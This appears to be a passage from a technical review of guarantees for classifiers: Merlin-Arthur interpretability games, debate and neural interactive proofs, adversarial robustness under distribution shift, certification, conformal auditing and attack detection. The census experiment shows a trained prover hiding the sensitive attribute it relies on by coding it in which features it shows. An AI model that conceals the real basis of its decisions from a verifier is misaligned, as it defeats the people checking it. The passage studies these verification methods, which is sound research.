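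### Tests on handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues first checked whether a practical Morgana prevents Merlin and Arthur from using features as a code. They trained the programs with and without Morgana to distinguish five digits. To detect a code, they compared the information in a feature with the information Arthur must have received. Suppose the features alone leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the digit, but Arthur errs on only 2% of images. By Fano's inequality, Arthur's remaining uncertainty is at most 0.18 bits, so at least 0.82 bits must have come from Merlin's choice of feature.

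Without Morgana, Arthur's error stayed low even when the features were uninformative. When she was included and the soundness error was below 5%, the measure of coded information fell to zero, and Arthur made more mistakes when Merlin could show only a few pixels. This is good evidence that even an imperfect adversary changes what Merlin shows.

The researchers tested the precision bound on two pairs of digits, 2 and 4, and 6 and 9. They estimated the precision of a feature by counting the MNIST images that contain exactly the same pixels. One feature from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them fours, and one from a 2 appeared in 16 images, all of them twos. A feature with a true precision of about 0.8 could still match 13 out of 13, although averaging over many features makes the overall estimate more reliable. The estimates are also biased upward if they include the image the feature came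 from, because that image always has the right class.

The calculated bound was always below the estimated precision. It was close when Merlin could show many pixels and fell sharply when he could show only a few. One reason is that Arthur then tended to stop recognising one of the two digits. If he recognised every 4 but no 2, the worst-class completeness error would be 100% and the bound would be useless, even if the features for 4 were excellent. The bound was also loose when Merlin was a U-Net and Morgana an optimiser, because she could search the test images directly while he relied on what he had learned in training.

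To calculate the bound, Wäldchen and colleagues had to assume that κ and α are constants of moderate size. They see the results as evidence for this assumption, but say it needs testing on more datasets. The evidence is also indirect, because κ is a maximum over all sets of features. The experiment can only show that these trained programs did not exploit a large κ, not that κ is small.

### Hiding an attribute in the census data

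Another experiment tested whether Merlin could hide the real basis of a decision. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier on the census data to accept only men, with Merlin showing one attribute per person. They penalised Merlin for showing "sex" and removed "marital status" and "relationship", which are strongly correlated with sex. The parameter γ sets the weight of Morgana's features relative to Merlin's in Arthur's training loss.

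| Soundness | Penalty for showing "sex" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (γ = 0) | None | Merlin shows "sex" |
| Ignored (γ = 0) | 3.5 | Merlin shows "education" for men and "hours per week" for women |
| At least 90% (γ = 0.67) | 3.5 | Merlin shows "sex" despite the penalty |
| At least 90% (γ = 0.67) | 10 | Merlin hides "sex", and accuracy falls to 0.45 |

In the second row, Merlin's choice of attribute tells Arthur the person's sex, whatever the attribute's value. Morgana could break this code by showing a man's working hours or a woman's education. Once the developers require soundness, Merlin has to reveal the attribute or lose accuracy.

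Six popular explanation methods failed a comparable test. For each method, the researchers trained a separate network to predict sex while keeping the method from highlighting that attribute. Every network was more than 98% accurate, yet none of the explanations gave "sex" much weight.

Arthur could still discriminate against many of the people he classifies, although Wäldchen and colleagues describe his accuracy of 0.45 as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination has stopped. Chance is 50% only for a classifier that must always choose between two answers, and Arthur may decline to answer. If Morgana never misses a feature that would mislead Arthur, a soundness of 90% means that Merlin's features lead Arthur to the wrong sex for at most 10% of people. Arthur would then be right for 45% and wrong for at most 10%, so at least 82% of his answers would be correct.

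When the researchers put "marital status" and "relationship" back, Merlin hid "sex" and Arthur still reached 71% accuracy, mostly from "relationship". This agrees with the theory, because "relationship" carries information about sex. The adversary forces Merlin to show an informative attribute, but a person still has to recognise it as a stand-in for the protected attribute.

### Why debate needs different guarantees

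In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, Arthur sees both sides' features together. The dataset in which this lets him classify perfectly from useless features forms a chain as Wäldchen and colleagues print it, and the features at its two ends do reveal the class. Joining the ends into a ring fixes this, as in these six images:

| Objects in the image | Class | Merlin shows |
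|---|---|---|
| Cup, lamp | First | Cup |
| Lamp, chair | Second | Lamp |
| Chair, plant | First | Chair |
| Plant, clock | Second | Plant |
| Clock, vase | First | Clock |
| Vase, cup | Second | Vase |

Every object appears once in each class, so its precision is 1/2. If Morgana shows the other object in the image, the two objects together identify the image. If she repeats Merlin's object or shows nothing, Arthur correctly assumes that the image is the one for which Merlin would show that object.

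If Arthur has to judge each object separately, the best balanced strategy has completeness and soundness errors of 1/3. Here κ is 2, and the bound guarantees an average precision of only 1/6, which is lower than the true value of 1/2 but not misleading. A similar bound for debate would need restrictions on the data or on Arthur's strategy. The example shows only that a judge's accuracy is not evidence that the features are informative. It is not an objection to debate as a way of getting right answers, because the judge in the debate makes no mistakes.

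### Later interactive-proof classifiers

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) place Merlin-Arthur classifiers and debate in a common framework. They consider these two-prover designs stronger in theory than an earlier one-prover design, but note that researchers had applied the original versions only to very simple problems. In their main protocol, the verifier (Arthur's role) can question a single prover over several rounds. In theory, this lets the verifier check harder problems than it could with one message from Merlin or Morgana.

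Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on Python programs, some of which contained a small bug. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained to work alone. When they changed the training method, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the protocols' average accuracy changed little. Part of the original advantage therefore came from the training method. But the change made every protocol better on the hardest cases, measured by how often the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts at the same program.

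The classical definition of an interactive proof requires a low error on every input, not just on average. Such a guarantee would hold on T as well as on D, however the frequencies differ, as long as it covered every input in T and the labelling rule stayed the same. But neural networks learn from samples, and Hammond and Adam-Day prove that training for a low average error limits the worst-case error only under conditions that do not always hold. They also propose an adversary that searches for the worst inputs, which must be able to produce any possible input. For photographs, someone would also have to know the right label for each one. They warn that their current methods do not guarantee safety.

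*Neural Concept Verifier*, presented in 2026, deals with scale by playing the game on concepts that a pretrained network extracts from each image. Berkant Turan and Sebastian Pokutta worked on both this paper and the original. The paper reports better results than the pixel-based version on complex images and less reliance on misleading correlations. It also extends the precision bound to more than two classes by comparing each class with all the others, but it uses the bound only as motivation and does not measure it in the experiments.

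Using concepts can make an optimal Morgana feasible to compute. With 100 concepts, she can try every set of three, so developers no longer need to estimate α, although κ remains unknown. Estimating precision also requires the selected concepts to recur across images. The approach works for short lists of discrete concepts, but not for the dense numerical descriptions that some pretrained networks produce.

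The game also takes the list of concepts as given. If biased photographs have trained the pretrained network to detect a hull wherever there is open water, Merlin can show "hull" for a picture of an empty sea. A reviewer who sees only the concept would have no reason to suspect the dataset.

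## Testing the guarantee on data from other sources

Searching images from D cannot reveal a feature that misleads only in T. Developers can instead freeze the finished classifier, collect labelled images from another source, and attack or certify the classifier on those images.

### Comparing the two drops

Accuracy under attack can fall on new data because the classifier gets more images wrong before anyone alters them, or because it gets them right by a smaller margin, so that more attacks succeed. Dividing accuracy under attack by ordinary accuracy helps to tell these causes apart, because it gives the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack.

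Suppose a classifier gets 90% of images right on D and 72% under attack, so 80% of its correct answers survive the attack. If the figures on new data are 75% and 60%, the survival rate is still 80%, and accuracy under attack fell only because the classifier makes more mistakes on unaltered images. If the figures are instead 88% and 53%, accuracy on unaltered images has hardly changed, but the survival rate has fallen to about 60%. Developers who tested only unaltered images would miss this loss.

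### Same content, different robustness

Ordinary accuracy can stay the same while robustness changes a great deal, as Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, showed early on. They altered the images in two benchmarks without changing what the images showed. In MNIST, they averaged each pixel with its neighbours in a small square and kept the original value wherever it was higher, which blurs the edges of the digits. In CIFAR-10, they changed the saturation. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1 and a saturation level p,

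new value = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

Level 2 leaves the image as it was. Higher levels push values towards 0 or 1, so that at level 8 a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83. Lower levels pull values towards mid-grey. Ding and colleagues then trained new networks on each version, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

| Version of the dataset | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, under attack |
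|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 × 8 pixels | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 1 | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |

Certificates were just as sensitive. A method for training provably robust networks gave a certified error of 3.0% on rounded MNIST and 37.7% on the original dataset.

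One of their theoretical examples shows how this can happen. Suppose every pixel value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the label depends on whether the first pixel is above 0.5. With a budget of 0.1, an adversary can fool a perfect classifier on 20% of images. A reversible map can then change the images so that the label depends on whether the average of all the pixels is above 0.5. A perfect classifier still exists, because it can undo the map first. But the average of 3,072 such pixels is almost always within 0.1 of 0.5, so the adversary now succeeds on more than 99% of images.

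Ding and colleagues looked for a simple property of a dataset that would predict its robustness but found none. Larger distances between classes tended to go with higher robustness. But when they rescaled the original and rounded versions of MNIST to match a smoothed version's average distance between classes, accuracy under attack was still higher on the original (94.6%) and rounded (98.6%) versions than on the smoothed one (91.3%).

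These results show that a training method's score on one dataset is poor evidence of its score on another. They do not show how a trained classifier performs when its inputs change, because each network was trained and tested on the same version of the data. Ding and colleagues also brightened and darkened CIFAR-10 to imitate different lighting. Accuracy under attack again varied widely, while the results of ordinary training hardly changed.

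### How much robustness finished classifiers lose

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 robust classifiers, already trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, by attacking them on 23 kinds of shifted data. Eight were separately built datasets with the same classes, including new photographs and artistic renditions. The other 15 were corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and low contrast, each at five levels of severity. Each classifier needed 80 rounds of attacks, so Li and colleagues used an attack about 32 times as fast as AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, after checking that it gave similar results.

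Accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models. Some shifts caused much larger drops, such as 30 points for fog and 38 for the renditions on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks.

The model with the highest accuracy under attack on the original CIFAR-10 images lost more robustness than ordinary accuracy. Its ordinary accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0%, while its accuracy under attack fell from 70.7% to 44.4%. The survival rate therefore dropped from 76% to 58%.

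Li and colleagues conclude that progress on D brings diminishing returns elsewhere, because more robust models lose more points. This is partly arithmetic, since they have more to lose. The weakest of the 20 models in the main comparison fell from 43.3% to 25.3% robust accuracy. It lost 18 points while the best model lost 26, but it kept only 58% of its robust accuracy, compared with 63% for the best model. The best model's lead shrank from 27 points to 19 but remained large.

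Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, gave the classifiers an easier task by training each one on several sources before testing it on one it had never seen. The results for adversarial training with a budget of 2/255 were:

| Collection | Ordinary accuracy, familiar → unseen source | Accuracy under attack, familiar → unseen source | Correct answers that survive |
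|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 82% → 75% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 73% → 65% |
| VLCS (photographs from several datasets) | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 74% → 68% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 74% → 14% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images from hospitals) | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 87% → 67% |

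Alhamoud and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that robustness carries over to unseen sources. Much of it does in most of the collections, but almost none remains on the wildlife camera images. The hospital result is the most worrying for anyone who checks only ordinary accuracy. A hospital that tested the classifier on its own unaltered images would find that accuracy had fallen by 4 points and might reasonably accept that, although accuracy under attack had fallen by 22 points.

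Certificates were also computed on the unseen sources by randomized smoothing. On PACS, the average certified radius against pixel changes fell by about 6%, but certified performance at the unseen hospital fell about four times as much.

### Whether robustness on D predicts robustness elsewhere

Across the 706 models, robustness on D was usually a good predictor of how the models would rank on shifted data. For most of the 23 shifts, a linear fit to robustness on D explained more than 90% of the variation in robustness on the shifted data. Ordinary accuracy on D was a poor predictor, and on CIFAR-10 it had no evident relationship with robustness on shifted data. According to Li and colleagues' project website, an earlier analysis by the leaderboard RobustBench covered only 39 models and three shifts.

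The line was much less reliable for noise, fog, low contrast and some of the separately built datasets. For these shifts, it became even less reliable when Li and colleagues excluded the poorer models, so it is least reliable for the models a developer would choose. One model that ranked 22nd for robustness on D lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

Robustness on shifted data can also correlate strongly with robustness on D and still be much lower. For fog on ImageNet, the line had a slope of about 0.1, so 10 extra points of robustness on D came with only about one extra point in fog. Li and colleagues extended their lines to a model with perfect robustness on D and got predicted ceilings on shifted data of 66% (ℓ∞ attacks) and 71% (ℓ2 attacks) for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. A line through just the two CIFAR-10 models compared above gives 65%. These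 figures assume that the trend continues far beyond the best existing models, so they are forecasts for current methods, not limits on what is possible.

Fitting such a line takes labelled images from T and a collection of models. Li and colleagues suggest a way to do without the labels. They measured how often pairs of robust models gave the same answer on attacked images, and found that agreement on D predicted agreement on shifted data almost perfectly. An existing method uses this kind of pattern to estimate ordinary accuracy without labels. But Li and colleagues examined only two shifts, and agreement is weak evidence of correctness if all the models learned the same misleading correlation from D.

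Visual similarity is also a poor predictor of how well certified robustness carries over to new sources. Alhamoud and colleagues measured how much each part of PACS differed from the rest, using a standard score computed from a pretrained network's features. Photographs differed most, yet certified robustness carried over to them best, and against some changes to the images it was higher than on the sources used for training.

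A method designed for shifted data does not help against attacks either. A leading method for corrupted images reached 83.5% ordinary accuracy on the shifted versions of CIFAR-10, but under attack it correctly classified only 1.0% of the original images and 0.5% of the shifted ones.

### Certifying natural changes

A test on collected images covers only the fog or lighting that happens to appear in them. A certificate could cover a whole range of such changes, but not with the usual small limit, ε, on how much the pixel values can change. *TSS* (2020) gives the example of a car photographed at an angle. Rotating the picture by 10° still shows a car but changes the pixel values far more than a small ε allows.

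Randomized smoothing can handle rotations by adding noise to the angle instead of the pixels. Alhamoud and colleagues did so on PACS. If the random rotations are spread evenly between −σ and σ, the certified radius is σ(p_A − p_B), where p_A and p_B are again the shares of the two most common classes. With σ = 20° and shares of 90% and 10%, rotating the image by up to 16° cannot change the answer. For changes that lack such a simple description, like zoom blur, *GSmooth* (2022) trains a neural network to imitate the change and adds noise inside that network.

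Robey learns the change itself from data. A model of natural variation is a network G that takes an image x and a setting δ and returns an altered image G(x, δ). Developers might train G on clear and snowy street scenes until it can turn one into the other, with δ controlling how the snow looks. They can then train the classifier against the worst settings of δ, much as adversarial training uses the worst pixel changes. Robey also reuses models learned on one dataset to train classifiers on another.

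The thesis then treats G and the classifier as a single network and tries to prove that the answer stays correct for every δ within some radius. Many generators contain S-shaped functions, which verification software handles poorly, so the method encloses each curve between straight lines and searches for a δ that makes the answer wrong. If the δ it finds fools only this simplified version and not the real network, the method tightens the lines around that point and searches again. Robey uses MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contain very small images, to measure how large a radius the method can prove and how quickly.

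The resulting certificate covers the images that G can produce. The proof does not establish whether those include the real snow images in T. Wäldchen and colleagues note that no method yet bounds the quality of generators that fill in hidden parts of an input.

A generator trained on D will also tend to repeat D's bias. In PASCAL VOC, many horse photographs carried a source tag in one corner, and classifiers learned to treat the tag as a sign of a horse. Suppose developers suspect this and test for it by hiding the corner and letting a generator fill it in. The generator learned from the same photographs, so it may paint the tag back whenever the rest of the picture shows a horse. The classifier's answers would then hardly change, which would wrongly suggest that it doesn't rely on the tag.

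A certificate could fail in the same way. The dangerous image in T is a car with the tag, but if no car in D has the tag, the generator is unlikely to produce one that does. The developers could then prove that every generated car gets the right label, even though pasting the tag onto a real photograph of a car would fool the classifier. Pasting is a better test here because it deliberately breaks the correlation, as Moayeri and colleagues did with backgrounds, but someone must first notice the tag.

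### Auditing the classifier after deployment

Once the classifier is in use, developers can draw examples from T itself. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use a small labelled sample from T without changing the classifier. They train an audit model on part of the sample to predict whether the classifier's answer to an input is correct. They then use the rest to set the threshold for prediction sets, by the conformal method described earlier.

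With two classes, the audit model's output replaces the classifier's confidence. If the classifier answers "boat" and the audit model gives that answer a 30% chance of being right, the method assigns a probability of 0.3 to "boat" and 0.7 to the other class. A confident classifier that has become unreliable in T then tends to produce sets containing both classes.

If the developers choose an error rate of 10%, the sets contain the right class at least 90% of the time on T, no matter how poor the audit model is or what the shift is. This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so nine examples are enough for a finite threshold. The stricter guarantee discussed earlier, with a 5% risk of an unlucky sample, required 29 examples.

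An average over T can hide a group of inputs on which the sets nearly always fail. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the population and learned nothing about the rest. It can reach 90% coverage while being wrong on every unfamiliar case. A second version of their method therefore sorts inputs by the audit model's output and calibrates for the resulting groups. For a group defined by the classifier's true reliability, the guarantee is

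coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1 + α) · (share of inputs the audit model puts on the wrong side) / (share of inputs in the group)

where α is the chosen error rate. Suppose α is 10% and the unreliable group makes up 20% of inputs. If the audit model misplaces 2% of all inputs, the guaranteed coverage for that group is 79%. If it misplaces 5%, the guarantee falls to 62.5%. The developers cannot observe the share of misplaced inputs directly, because the true reliability of each input is unknown.

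None of this accounts for an attacker, because the coverage holds only for inputs that resemble the calibration sample, and altered inputs do not resemble it. An attacker can also target the audit model and make it accept a wrong answer. The earlier correction, which raises the threshold by the maximum amount an attack can change the score, would work here only if it also accounted for attacks on the audit model.

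### Detecting an attack in a batch of inputs

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for attacks without using labels. Its detector compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones to test whether both could come from the same distribution. It uses the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. One statistic compares how widely these features are spread in each set. For another, the detector adds a little random noise to every input and compares how the features respond, since adversarial examples tend to lie close to a decision boundary and to be less stable.

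To test whether a difference is large enough to matter, the detector repeatedly shuffles the two sets together, splits them at random and recomputes the statistics. It raises an alarm only if the statistics from the original split are unusual compared with those from the random splits. This keeps the false-alarm rate at a chosen level α as long as clean batches come from the same distribution as the reference set.

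Earlier detectors of this type mainly compared average features and needed large batches. In one test, such a detector caught 91% of adversarial batches of 100 inputs but only 59% of batches of 20. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, USAD detected nearly all adversarial batches of ten inputs, at least 24.8% more than the other detectors. It also beat them when only a fifth of the inputs in a batch were adversarial.

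USAD cannot in general tell a harmless shift from an attack. Zhou, Tian and colleagues acknowledge that it tests whether distributions are equal, so a harmless change may trigger it by altering the same statistics as an attack. If the reference images come from D and T contains more night scenes, the detector may raise alarms with no attacker present. The promised false-alarm rate therefore requires clean reference images from T. Even with these, the rate may not hold if images are batched in order of arrival, because ten consecutive images taken at midnight are not a random sample of the whole day.

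At α = 0.05, a system that receives 10,000 images a day in batches of ten would also raise about 50 false alarms daily even if nothing had shifted. An alarm is a reason to inspect or label some of the batch, but it does not void a robustness guarantee, which is supposed to hold under attack. The absence of an alarm does not confirm the guarantee either, since a misleading feature may become more common without changing the statistics much.

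### A worked check

Suppose developers claim that their classifier's robust error on T is at most 25% at a stated budget. On D, the classifier has 92% ordinary accuracy, 83% accuracy under attack and 80% certified accuracy. The developers freeze the claim and the classifier, then collect 500 labelled images at random from the place of use.

With 500 images and 95% confidence, the sampling term in Hoeffding's inequality is 0.055. Attacks can void the claim, and certificates can support it:

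| Result on the 500 images | Conclusion about the claim |
|---|---|
| The attack makes the classifier wrong on 153 or more | Void, because the robust error is above 25% |
| At most 97 are misclassified or lack a certificate | Supported, because the robust error is below 25% |
| Neither | Undecided; a stronger attack, a tighter certificate or more images may settle it |

Suppose the classifier gets 440 of the unaltered images right, but only 330 under attack. It fails on 170 images under attack, so the claim does not hold. Ordinary accuracy has fallen only 4 points, to 88%, which would cause little concern on its own. The survival rate has fallen from 90% to 75%, so most of the loss comes from smaller margins, not from ordinary mistakes.

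If the claim covers each class separately, the developers have to count failures within each class. For a class with 100 images, the sampling term is 0.12, so 38 failures would void a limit of 25%. The threshold is slightly higher if they test several classes and want 95% confidence in all the results together. If they retrain the classifier on these images, they will need new images from T to test it again.
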